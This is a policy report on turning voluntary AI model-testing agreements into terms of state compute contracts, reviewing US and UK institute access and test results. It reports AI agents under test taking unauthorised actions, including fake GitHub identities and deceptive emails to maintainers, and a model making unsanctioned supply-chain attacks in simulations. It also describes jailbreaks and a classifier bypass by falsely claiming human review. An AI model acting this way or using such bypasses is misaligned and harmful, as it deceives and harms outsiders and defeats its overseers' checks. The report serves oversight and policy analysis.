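# Turning voluntary AI testing agreements into terms of compute contracts

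## What are testing agreements and compute contracts?

In a testing agreement, a company that builds AI models lets a government body examine a new model, usually before the public can use it. A compute contract is a binding agreement in which a state provides such a company with computing power, or with the land and electricity to run its own computers. The two have mostly developed separately. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability, submit to testing voluntarily. A testing clause in a compute contract would require the developer to let the state examine its models in exchange for computing power.

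### Two institutes with changing names

Britain and the United States run the best-known testing bodies. The British one began in April 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, and the government made it permanent that November as the AI Safety Institute (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, 2023). Since 14 February 2025 it has been called the AI Security Institute. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It also began as the AI Safety Institute, following an executive order President Biden issued in 2023. The Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and then into the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026, "super intelligence" being the President's preferred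 term for artificial intelligence. Because the names keep changing, "the US institute" and "the UK institute" are safer to use.

ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put the US institute's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's, and reported in November that the US office had no permanent leader. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. But the institutes' capacity limits any scheme that would send them more models. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as the UK institute was then called, said that it could not evaluate every released model. It said it chose among them by estimating which were most likely to have harmful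 capabilities, based partly on the computing power used to train them.

### What a tester does with an unreleased model

Testers want to know what harm a model would help a person do, what it might do when it acts by itself, and how well its safeguards hold up. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. The cheapest method is a fixed set of questions that a computer can put to many models. The UK institute's researchers did this with 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between the models of 2021 and those of 2023. Such scores are a rough guide to what needs closer testing. In red-teaming, experts in the field may then spend days trying to get dangerous help from the model or break its safeguards. In an uplift study, people attempt a task with the model's help, and the testers compare their results with those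 of people using existing tools such as internet search.

Other tests concern agents, which are models that can use software tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision. In a common exercise, testers hide a "flag" in a computer system, and the agent has to break in and find it. The AI Security Institute publishes some of its results. In September 2026, it found that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than the company's earlier models. The tests themselves carry risks. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, agents that the institute was testing took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

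The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes testing in tiers, where a worrying result in a quick test triggers a slower one. Automated tests take one to two weeks, including checks and a report. Tests with more manual work take another one to two weeks, and full red-teaming or an uplift study can take several more. A model that produced worrying results at every stage could therefore take a month or longer to test. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order issued in June, provides for a voluntary scheme in which US agencies would see the most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before the developer releases them to other trusted partners. If US testing took as long as British testing, those 30 days would leave little time to spare.

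Which version of a model the tester receives matters as much as when they receive it. A model that refuses a question about nerve agents may still be able to answer it, and a tester with only the public version cannot easily tell whether the model lacks the information or its safeguards are blocking the answer. For this reason, as NIST notes, developers frequently give the US institute versions with reduced or removed safeguards. "Access to the model" can therefore mean access to quite different versions, and if an agreement doesn't define the phrase, the developer decides which one to provide.

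After testing, the developer gets feedback and still decides whether to release the model. The AI Safety Institute described its work as a "secondary check" and said that it did not aim to declare any system safe. The AI Security Institute explained that the science was too young for a test to serve as a certificate. A duty to submit a model for testing is therefore less demanding than a duty to act on the results, and a contract could require only the first.

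### Why both sides want access early

Early access is valuable to a government mostly because the developer can still repair a weak safeguard or hold the model back. After launch the developer has fewer options, and with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, it has almost none, since nobody can recall the copies. The UK institute still examines leading systems both before and after deployment, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Governments also want early warning for themselves. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology tasked the institute with minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI, and argued that only governments can run tests on national security questions, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge.

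Developers benefit from that same knowledge. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the government teams bring expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling, and that their feedback helps the company withstand sophisticated misuse. OpenAI reports joint red-teaming of its safeguards against biological misuse and says that flaws testers found in its products were quickly fixed. It also lists wider adoption of AI as a benefit. On the government side, the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the work is meant both to teach governments about the risks and to help developers strengthen their systems.

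These accounts come from the partners themselves, so they are weak evidence of how well the testing works, but better evidence of why developers take part. A developer that gets free, skilled criticism has a reason to continue, even though testing takes staff time, may delay a launch, and lets outsiders handle a product that competitors would love to see. The June 2026 order addresses the concern about outsiders by making access subject to confidentiality and intellectual-property protection.

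### No power to demand a model

Neither institute began with a legal right of access to AI models. The British founding paper said that the institute was not a regulator and would not be responsible for release decisions. Its access depended on pledges that leading companies had made to the earlier taskforce, which the government hoped they would extend to the new body. Three years later, the institute still had no statutory powers for model access, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed among ten gaps in Britain's safety framework in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report to the House of Commons. The committee wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when public and company assessments differ.

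The American position is similar. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the US institute's own page, lists making "voluntary agreements" with developers among the institute's tasks. The June 2026 order goes further and provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. That section does not mention leases, grants or other contracts as a route to testing, so it neither creates nor expressly forbids a testing clause.

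Access based on goodwill proved fragile in the autumn of 2026. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. The pressure came from a third party, and the institute had no legal right to insist on access.

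### When a promise becomes a contract

A government can acquire a right by contract without passing a law. Suppose a developer tells a minister that it will send its next model for testing. Under English and American law, that promise generally binds the developer only if it receives or is promised something of value in return (lawyers call this consideration), although English law also lets people bind themselves by signing a formal deed. Both sides must also intend to be legally bound. Courts usually presume this of business dealings, but the parties can defeat the presumption by writing that their document has no legal force. The terms must also be definite enough for a judge to tell whether someone has broken them. A promise of "early access to important models" would invite argument over which models and how early.

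There must also be a remedy, which is what the injured side can get if the other breaks the agreement. The usual remedy is damages, a sum of money that puts the injured side where it would have been if the other had performed. Damages suit testing badly because nobody knows how much money a government loses when a model is released untested. Courts can sometimes order a party to perform, but they do so sparingly and may not hear the case until months after the model's release. A contract for continuing supply allows a more practical remedy, since the parties can agree in advance that the supplier may stop supplying.

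A memorandum of understanding is a signed statement of what the parties intend to do, usually written so that no court will enforce it. The US institute's first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, took this form. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each as a framework for access to major new models before and after release. Even if unenforceable, a memorandum tells staff on both sides what to expect, and a company that ignores it will be expected to explain why. A judge would determine its legal status from the wording, not the title, and some parts, commonly those on confidentiality, can be binding.

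Several other kinds of agreement fall between the memorandum and the ordinary commercial contract, or outside that range. In a research agreement, the parties pool staff, equipment or information for a joint project. American federal laboratories use a standard form called the cooperative research and development agreement, which lets the laboratory contribute almost anything except money. This agreement can set binding terms on secrecy and ownership of the results, but it often lets either side leave at short notice.

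A grant is money, or something else of value, that a state gives for a public purpose, usually with conditions. English courts may treat a grant as a contract or as a conditional gift, depending on its terms. The distinction may not matter much for a testing clause, because a well-drafted grant lets the funder stop payment or demand its money back in either case. A lease is a contract that gives a tenant exclusive possession of land or a building for a set period, normally in return for rent. It also creates a property right, which generally makes it harder to end early than a grant, and a tenant that has just built a data centre on the site is likely to resist leaving.

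### What the state has to offer

"Compute" is the industry's word for processing power, which today comes mostly from large numbers of specialised chips. States provide it in three main forms. The most direct is time on a supercomputer that the state owns or pays for, such as Isambard-AI in Bristol, which is part of a British national pool called the AI Research Resource. Users receive an allocation of hours under written access terms, and the UK institute has priority access to the pool. Isambard-AI has roughly 5,400 chips, while the largest private clusters have hundreds of thousands, so time on it is worth far more to a university or a young company than to OpenAI or Google.

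A state can also help pay for computing power that private companies own, through subsidised chips or credit with a cloud company. India does this under its IndiaAI Mission, which lowers the price that startups and researchers pay to rent chips from private providers. Legally, this support is usually a grant or something close to it.

In the third form, the state offers land, a power connection or faster permits for a private data centre. The biggest developers need this because they can buy chips but struggle to find enough electricity and places to build. In 2025 the US Department of Energy chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory, for companies to build on. Such land is usually leased, and the lease can include a testing clause. A permit, however, is an official permission under a statute, not a contract, so an agency can attach only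 the conditions that the statute allows.

The agency that provides compute may not be the one that does the testing. In the United States, the Department of Energy controls the four sites, while the testing institute is part of the Department of Commerce. If a lease for one of those sites included a testing clause, the tenant would have to satisfy an institute that hadn't signed the lease, and the Department of Energy would have to rely on that institute to determine whether the tenant had complied.

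Such a clause could have three effects, possibly at the same time. The first is hardening, in which clearer duties, an outside judge or real penalties give developers more reason to keep the promise. The second is crowding out, in which developers that used to cooperate willingly do only what the contract demands, because someone now pays for, orders or polices their cooperation. The third is that developers without a compute contract could come to see the voluntary baseline, the testing developers accept when no law or contract requires it, as optional.

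## What did developers promise in 2024?

By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute. The UK AI Safety Institute was testing unreleased models based on pledges that no one had published in full, and more than a dozen companies had accepted a list of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. As far as the public record shows, only in the US memoranda did developers agree in 2024 to give a named government body their models before release. Nobody appears to have published those memoranda.

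### The American memoranda

NIST announced the two memoranda in a short press release on 29 August 2024, and most of what the public knows about their terms comes from it. Each memorandum "establishes the framework" for the US institute to receive access to "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the company would also jointly research how to evaluate capabilities and safety risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute "plans to" give feedback on possible safety improvements, in close collaboration with the UK institute.

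If those sentences were a contract, they would require the developer to give access, the institute to give feedback (or at least plan to), and both to do some research. Nothing in NIST's account obliges a developer to wait for the results, answer the feedback or change the model. NIST also did not state how many days before release the access begins, so a developer that sent its model the night before a launch would arguably have complied. Nor did it explain what makes a model "major", or whether the institute gets a version without safeguards.

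The signatories' own descriptions don't quite match either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced an agreement on "pre-release testing of our future models", without the word "major", in a post quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*. Partners on good terms can work around the difference, but it would matter a great deal in a lawsuit over a model that OpenAI considered a minor update.

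The memoranda may well settle these points, but a NIST spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the agency was not sharing them because of "commercial sensitivities", and no copy seems to have been published since. In May 2026, NIST announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and disclosed that it had renegotiated earlier partnerships, but it again described the terms without publishing them. It said the agreements support testing in classified environments and were drafted to leave room to respond quickly to advances in AI. That flexibility is sensible in a research partnership, but in a contract it mostly helps whichever side wants to delay.

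Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, since a developer would not want competitors to learn when it hands over a model or how the testers connect to it. The definition of a "major" model and the length of a notice period seem less commercially sensitive, and an outsider would need them to judge whether anyone had broken the agreement.

NIST's announcement mentions no penalty for breaking the agreements, and memoranda of understanding do not normally carry one. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* contrasted the agreements with SB 1047, a California safety bill that would have punished violations. The bill was then awaiting the governor's decision, and he vetoed it a month later. Sixteen companies had already made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House, but FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*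 described the new agreements as deeper because they let the government review the models.

### What British access rested on

The UK institute published no memorandum with a developer in 2024. The one it announced that year was with its American counterpart. According to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, the two institutes agreed to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff. No developer signed the memorandum, and it cannot explain how either institute first got access to models, since an institute can share only the access it already has.

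The UK institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and passed the results to the US institute, FedScoop reported. This was about two months before Anthropic's memorandum with the US institute. The basis for the UK institute's access is hard to find.

At London Tech Week in 2023, Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, announced that some of the largest AI laboratories would give British researchers early access to new models for safety research. Tech Monitor named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among them. The government hoped to carry this pledge over from the earlier taskforce to the new institute. On the day the institute opened, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology described "unhindered" evaluations by its researchers as a goal, and wrote that it was still developing processes for companies to take action where governments identified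 risks.

That same day, 2 November 2023, political leaders and companies discussed testing at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. British ministers have since treated this meeting as the source of the institute's access. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of the session, lists ten companies (counting Google and Google DeepMind separately). The companies and governments "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models and expressed a "shared ambition" to put the session's outcomes into practice. They acknowledged that developers have a responsibility to devise and conduct their own safety tests, and agreed that potentially harmful capabilities should be tested before and after deployment.

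No company agrees in the statement to hand over a model. The statement makes governments responsible for ensuring that someone outside the company evaluates the frontier models "developed within their countries", and for most frontier models that country is the United States, not Britain. Other governments could expect to hear the results where sharing them was safe and appropriate, and they kept their own powers to protect their citizens.

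Ministers described the outcome in much firmer terms. A week later, they told Parliament that the UK welcomed "commitments from companies in attendance" to allow pre-deployment testing, according to Parallel Parliament (2023), a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings. Sunak told reporters that the companies had granted "privileged access", though UKTN (2023) found it unclear whether the plan was voluntary or binding.

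By the following April, speakers in the Commons treated the agreement as settled. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024) records Greg Clark, who chaired the science committee, asking whether the AI Security Institute had seen developers' upcoming models, "as was agreed at Bletchley Park". Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, replied that the institute was testing models before and after deployment "in line with the agreement we made at Bletchley Park". Clark also asked whether developers had changed their models at the institute's request. Donelan answered only that the government expected "relevant action" where testers found risks, and declined to name the models. The institute credited "the testing agreement at Bletchley" for the companies' engagement.

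The companies may have promised access at Bletchley in a conversation or private letter that the chair's statement left out, which would reconcile the two accounts. But the government's later statements suggest that the arrangements were unfinished. In May 2024, Computer Weekly reported, Clark's committee was already concerned by suggestions that the institute could not get unreleased models. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the government's reply in January 2025, in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). Wiggin's *Governance of AI*, the law firm's summary of the reply, reported that work was continuing on "securing access agreements" with frontier developers for testing before and after deployment. That wording suggests the government did not yet have what it needed from every developer.

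Some companies may have signed confidential agreements by then while others had not. *Voluntary approach to AI safety testing could stay, UK science minister says* (Hersey, 2024) describes a voluntary agreement under which developers submitted their models, so officials evidently thought they had some form of commitment. The same government reply does not clarify this because, according to Burges Salmon, another law firm, it treats many details of the institute's work with developers as too commercially sensitive to publish. A year later, the government would not confirm which companies had given the institute access to their latest models. A minister answered that it "does not give a running commentary" on such things (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

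An American drafter could in principle write a testing clause by tightening the 2024 memoranda, but a British drafter might find no comparable document, or might find a separate one for each company. Either way, a published clause would be the first publicly available British agreement to promise access before release.

### The memoranda Britain published in 2025

In 2025 the British government began publishing memoranda with developers. These are broad partnership documents that cover public services and scientific research as well as security, and little of the text is about testing.

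Anthropic's memorandum came first, in February. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the company and the technology department "will continue their research collaboration" through the institute to understand the capabilities and security risks of AI systems and to mitigate those risks. The memorandum does not mention unreleased models. The two sides also intend to explore infrastructure opportunities, including "securing the supply chain for advanced AI and the UK's future infrastructure", but this wording is too vague to show what they would do.

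OpenAI's memorandum, from July, is the most interesting of the three for compute contracts because it covers both computing infrastructure and model security. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the company agrees to work with the department on ways to deliver the government's infrastructure priorities. This may include exploring whether OpenAI will take part in AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for new data centres. In the next section, on security, the two sides agree to "collaborate to improve understanding of capabilities and security risks", which may include an expanded partnership with the institute and a new programme for sharing technical information. The two sections are not linked, so OpenAI would not have to share anything with the institute to gain or keep a place in a Growth Zone. OpenAI fairly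 described the contents as "non-binding commitments to explore".

Only Google DeepMind's memorandum, published in December, promises access. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) has the company "providing AISI with priority technical access to its frontier models". This is closer to a usable duty than anything in the other two, but the memorandum does not specify whom the institute has priority over. It could be the general public, other governments, or other outside researchers. Access on the morning of a launch might count. The same memorandum gives British scientists "priority access" to the company's scientific tools, and no one would read that as a right to inspect the tools before release.

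Google DeepMind seems to have started cooperating on testing before it had a formal agreement to do so. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, write that the company has worked with the institute since November 2023 to test its most capable models, two years before the memorandum. They also describe what appears to be a separate memorandum on safety research, under which the company will share access to its proprietary models, data and ideas. Again, they do not say when this would happen relative to a model's release.

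All three published memoranda are "voluntary, not legally binding". They also leave binding agreements unaffected, so a confidential contract could exist alongside any of them and remain in force. Google DeepMind's memorandum has the most elaborate legal terms. It names Google LLC of Mountain View, California, as the contracting party, although Demis Hassabis signed as Google DeepMind's chief executive. It lasts 36 months from the last signature. The word "shall" appears only in the provisions on handling data.

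One of those legal terms affects any plan to offer compute in return for testing. Under Google DeepMind's memorandum, taking part "will neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in any competitive process, present or future. Anthropic's and OpenAI's memoranda have a shorter and less clear line to similar effect. Lawyers sensibly include such terms to keep public purchasing fair, but the terms also mean that the department has disclaimed any intention of favouring Google DeepMind for its cooperation when it next awards a contract. A testing clause that applied equally to every company seeking public compute would probably not conflict with this, since no company would gain or lose by having signed the memorandum.

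### The Seoul commitments

The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024 and had added more signatories by February 2025. The copy in AGORA (2024), a database of AI policy documents, lists the first 16, which include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with companies from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. The commitments are expressly voluntary. The only one with a deadline is to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which was held in Paris in February 2025.

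In the first of eight numbered clauses, the companies say they will assess the risks of their frontier models at every stage, including before deployment. These assessments "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", and the clause gives home governments as one example of who might do the evaluating. "Should" is weaker than the "will" that introduces the clause, and "as appropriate" weakens it further. Even if the clause used "will" and dropped "as appropriate", a company would only have to consider a government's results if there were any. It wouldn't have to give the government a model to test.

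A company's "home government" is the government of the country where it has its headquarters. The British government announced these commitments jointly with South Korea, but it is not the home government of any of the first 16 signatories. (Google DeepMind is in London, but Google signed.) The UK institute can therefore take part under clause I only as an independent evaluator or as one of the "other bodies their governments deem appropriate". For an American model, the US government would decide whether the institute qualifies by the second route.

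Clauses II to V concern the company's own procedures. In clause II, each company agrees to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, with input from trusted actors, including home governments "as appropriate", and to check whether its models have crossed them. In clause III, it agrees to explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds, for instance by changing a model's behaviour or by guarding the weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model). In clause IV, the strongest, it agrees to set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot bring the risk down. In clause V, it promises to keep investing in its ability to do all this.

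The rest deals with accountability. In clause VI the companies promise to assign roles and sufficient resources to keeping the earlier commitments. In clause VII they promise to tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. They should still share more detailed information with trusted actors such as their home governments, "as appropriate". A company could satisfy this clause by providing the information in a written report.

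In Clause VIII, companies promise to explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing the risks of their models, so a company could comply by explaining that no government takes part. The signatories also affirm a list of current best practices that includes external red-teaming, but a private firm can do that work.

A developer could therefore keep every Seoul commitment without showing a government an unreleased model. It may also change how it meets the clauses, as long as it explains the change publicly. In July 2025, a member of Parliament asked what the government was doing to make signatories honour their commitments. The minister replied that the government expected them to "stand by their agreements" and that the institute was discussing the frameworks with developers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

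The Seoul commitments include a promise about what happens when test results are bad, but under clause IV the company chooses the threshold, measures the model and decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. The American memoranda, as NIST described them, bring in an outside tester but attach no consequence to the findings. A contract that copied only one of the two would lack either outside testing or a consequence for bad results.

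### What firmer wording looks like

NIST uses more formal agreements for other AI work. In early 2024 it set up a consortium attached to the US institute, since renamed the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, in which companies, universities and other organisations help develop ways of measuring AI systems. Members can contribute expertise, products, data or models, and NIST requires those it selects to sign a cooperative research and development agreement, the standard federal form for joint research.

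Agreements on this form normally have a fixed duration and let either side leave on written notice, commonly 30 days. Neither term appears in NIST's account of the memoranda. A 30-day notice period suits a research project but would work badly for testing, because a developer could give notice on the day it delivered a model and be free of its duties before a month-long test had finished.

Disputes usually go first to the people running the project, then to more senior officials, and only then to any formal process. This is cheap and keeps relations friendly, but a model could easily be released before the dispute is settled. Federal agencies generally offer no warranties and accept liability for damage only as far as statute allows, so a company takes on much of the risk of what it contributes. The 2026 incident with the UK institute's test agents made liability a practical question for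 model testing too.

Federal law also sets specific, public secrecy rules for these agreements. A laboratory may not disclose trade secrets that a company brings to the project, and it can protect some of the information the project produces for up to five years. Rules like these would address part of the objection that testing exposes a developer's secrets.

A second form, NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference*, is closer to model testing. It covers systems that outside organisations submit to ARIA, a research programme that measures how robust AI systems are. The opening paragraphs identify the parties, cite the statutes that give NIST its authority, and describe the provider's type of system. They also bar NIST from using the programme to test systems for "operational, oversight, reporting, or certification purposes".

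An equally clear statement of purpose would be useful in a compute contract, but it would have to say nearly the opposite of this one. A state that makes testing a condition of support wants at least to report whether the developer complied, and perhaps to act on the results. Developers may have accepted testing so readily partly because the institutes promised that it was research and not oversight.

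### Which promises a contract could copy

The table lists developers' promises and the 2023 statements on which British access was based. "None public" means that no such term appears in a published text or official announcement.

| Instrument and parties | Act promised | Timing | Exit | Remedy | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge to the UK taskforce, 2023: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Early or "priority" access to models | None public | None public | None public | Announced by the Prime Minister |
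| Bletchley statement, November 2023: ten companies, ten countries and the EU | Collaboration on testing | Tests before and after deployment | None | None | Full text |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024: 16 companies at first | Safety framework; risk assessment; no access for governments | Framework by the Paris summit; assessment before deployment | Companies may change their approach if they explain why | None | Full text |
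| US memoranda, August 2024: US institute with OpenAI and with Anthropic | Access to "major new models"; joint research | Before and after release, no number of days | None public | None public | Press release; text withheld |
| UK–Anthropic memorandum, February 2025 | Continued research with the UK institute | None | None | None; not legally binding | Full text |
| UK–OpenAI memorandum, July 2025 | Collaboration on security risks; possible information sharing | None | None | None; not legally binding | Full text |
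| UK–Google DeepMind memorandum, December 2025 | "Priority technical access" to frontier models | No reference to release | Ends after 36 months | None; not legally binding | Full text |

The most precise promise developers made in 2024 was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. It had a specific action and a deadline, and anyone could check online whether a company had kept it. A funder could copy it into a grant almost word for word, with a new date. But that would only get the funder a document, not access to a model.

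A contract could copy the testing terms in the American memoranda, which provide for access before a model's release and further access afterwards, but it would need to specify a number of days for these terms to be of much use. It could also copy the 36-month term in Google DeepMind's memorandum and that memorandum's practice of naming the legal entity that makes the promise. Naming the entity matters when a company trains models through one subsidiary and rents land through another.

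The key phrases in these documents would not work as terms of a compute contract. "Major new models" and "priority technical access" leave the developer to decide what it owes. The Seoul definition of frontier AI, models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", is better because it refers to something outside the developer's control. But two honest engineers could still disagree about whether a particular model met it, and without an outside judge the developer's view would prevail. Clause IV has the same problem. Its rule against deploying models above the threshold is clear enough for a contract, provided that someone other than the developer sets the threshold and measures whether a model exceeds it.

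## How have the voluntary agreements worked?

The two institutes have run dozens of tests since 2024, and in the cases that developers have written about, the testers found serious flaws and the developers fixed them. No public evidence shows a developer breaking a written promise to give a government access, but the companies promised little in writing and few of the terms are public. The clearest failure came in September 2026, when Anthropic withheld a new model from the UK institute, apparently because the White House had asked it to.

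### The first joint tests

In the autumn of 2024 the institutes jointly tested two models before their release: an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, which came out on 5 December. Each institute ran its own tests, and both gave the developer their initial findings before the launch. The table shows the main scores from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The "best other model" is the highest-scoring of the models the institutes used for comparison.

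| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best other model | OpenAI o1 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| US: improving other AI models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

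Neither model was far ahead of what the public could already use. o1 solved three cryptography challenges that no other model had solved, but the institutes otherwise found it roughly level with the other models. They warned that the smaller differences might fall within the margin of error.

The safeguard tests, which the institutes reported only for Claude, went worse. The US institute tried publicly available jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and in most cases they defeated the built-in safeguards. The UK institute added jailbreaks of its own and routinely got past the safeguards. Anthropic released the model anyway. The release broke no published promise, and NIST noted that other companies' safeguards had similar weaknesses and that a developer may have other defences. But NIST reported no change that Anthropic made in response, so the bad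 result had no visible effect on the launch.

It is unclear how long the testers had access to Claude. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described only "a limited period of access" in their technical report. They expected users with more time to find better ways to use the model and to defeat its safeguards.

The testers also got an earlier version of o1 than the public did. According to a second technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), it lacked some of the safety measures planned for the public version and had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. The testers wrote workarounds, but they thought a better-tuned version might score higher on many of the tests. A developer that supplies an early version gives testers more time, but the results may not apply to the final product.

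The institutes published the Claude results four weeks after that model's launch and the o1 results 13 days after o1's. The UK institute withheld its biology findings both times. Still, the reports are unusually full and let outsiders do some checking. For example, NIST's summary gives o1 a score of 36% on the British apprentice-level hacking tasks, while the technical report gives 46%, which equals the best other model's score. One figure is presumably a mistake, and readers can spot the discrepancy only because the institutes published both documents.

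### Flaws that developers fixed

The 2025 work seems to have been more useful to developers than these one-off tests. In July the US institute examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer and browses the web for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the testers found two flaws that could have let an attacker take remote control of the computer systems the agent was using and then impersonate the user on any website where the user had logged in. At first the testers thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws harmless. Then they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent itself, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

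The UK institute worked with OpenAI on its safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025, through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met roughly once a week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led OpenAI to change the product, how it enforced its rules or how it trained its filters. Towards the end, the testers could still find attacks that evaded the whole system, but only with sophisticated methods that set off many alarms along the way.

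Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks, before using it on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers found they could get past an early version by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material, and Anthropic patched the flaw. Another attack disguised a harmful exchange so well that Anthropic redesigned the system instead of patching that one flaw.

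Both companies chose which flaws to write about, and neither published a list of those it left unfixed, so outsiders cannot tell how often testers reported a flaw and the developer did nothing. The US institute does support the general claim of improvement, since NIST attributed "concrete security improvements" at both companies to the institute's work. The specific fixes are also believable because the companies had to admit embarrassing mistakes to describe them.

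According to these accounts, the developers also gave the testers a great deal without any legal duty. Anthropic supplied models at every level of protection, including none, along with its safeguard designs, lists of known weaknesses and live scores from its classifiers. It communicated with the testers daily during critical phases. OpenAI let the UK institute read the reasoning of its internal monitoring models and switched off the system that would normally ban the testers' accounts. A contract that required only access to the model 30 days before launch would secure much less. It would also not have covered the discovery of the ChatGPT Agent attack, because the US institute had early access to the product but red-teamed it after release.

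In July 2026, AI agents that the UK institute was testing acted against outsiders. The institute had given Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and turned off key safeguards against hacking. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software there. The institute has since begun building tighter network controls and live monitoring. The incident gives developers a respectable reason to hesitate before handing over a model without its safeguards.

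### The promise with a deadline

The Seoul signatories had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. In March 2025, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies that had published one, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Twenty companies had signed the commitments by then, so eight were missing from the list.

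METR's count is generous because it includes any company that has published a policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models. METR compares what the policies contain but does not measure whether companies follow them. The twelve include xAI, which had published only a draft in time for the Paris summit. xAI planned to release a revised version within three months but took about six.

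A public promise with a date but no penalty led about three-fifths of the companies to produce a document. The date probably helped, since journalists and campaigners knew when to start criticizing companies that hadn't produced one. A funder could do better with little effort by withholding computer time until the document arrives, at least with companies that want the computer time.

### A count without a list

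The US institute's figure of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 is the best single measure of how much testing has taken place, but it is hard to interpret. NIST gave the figure after describing evaluations before release, assessments after release and "other research", and did not divide the total among them or name the models. Some of the evaluations may have needed no cooperation from the developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the institute has published an evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anybody can download.

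The figure also has no denominator. Judging whether developers kept their word requires knowing how many "major new models" they released in the period and how many of those the institute saw in time. If it saw 40 out of 42, the voluntary system works very well, but it could just as easily have seen a minority.

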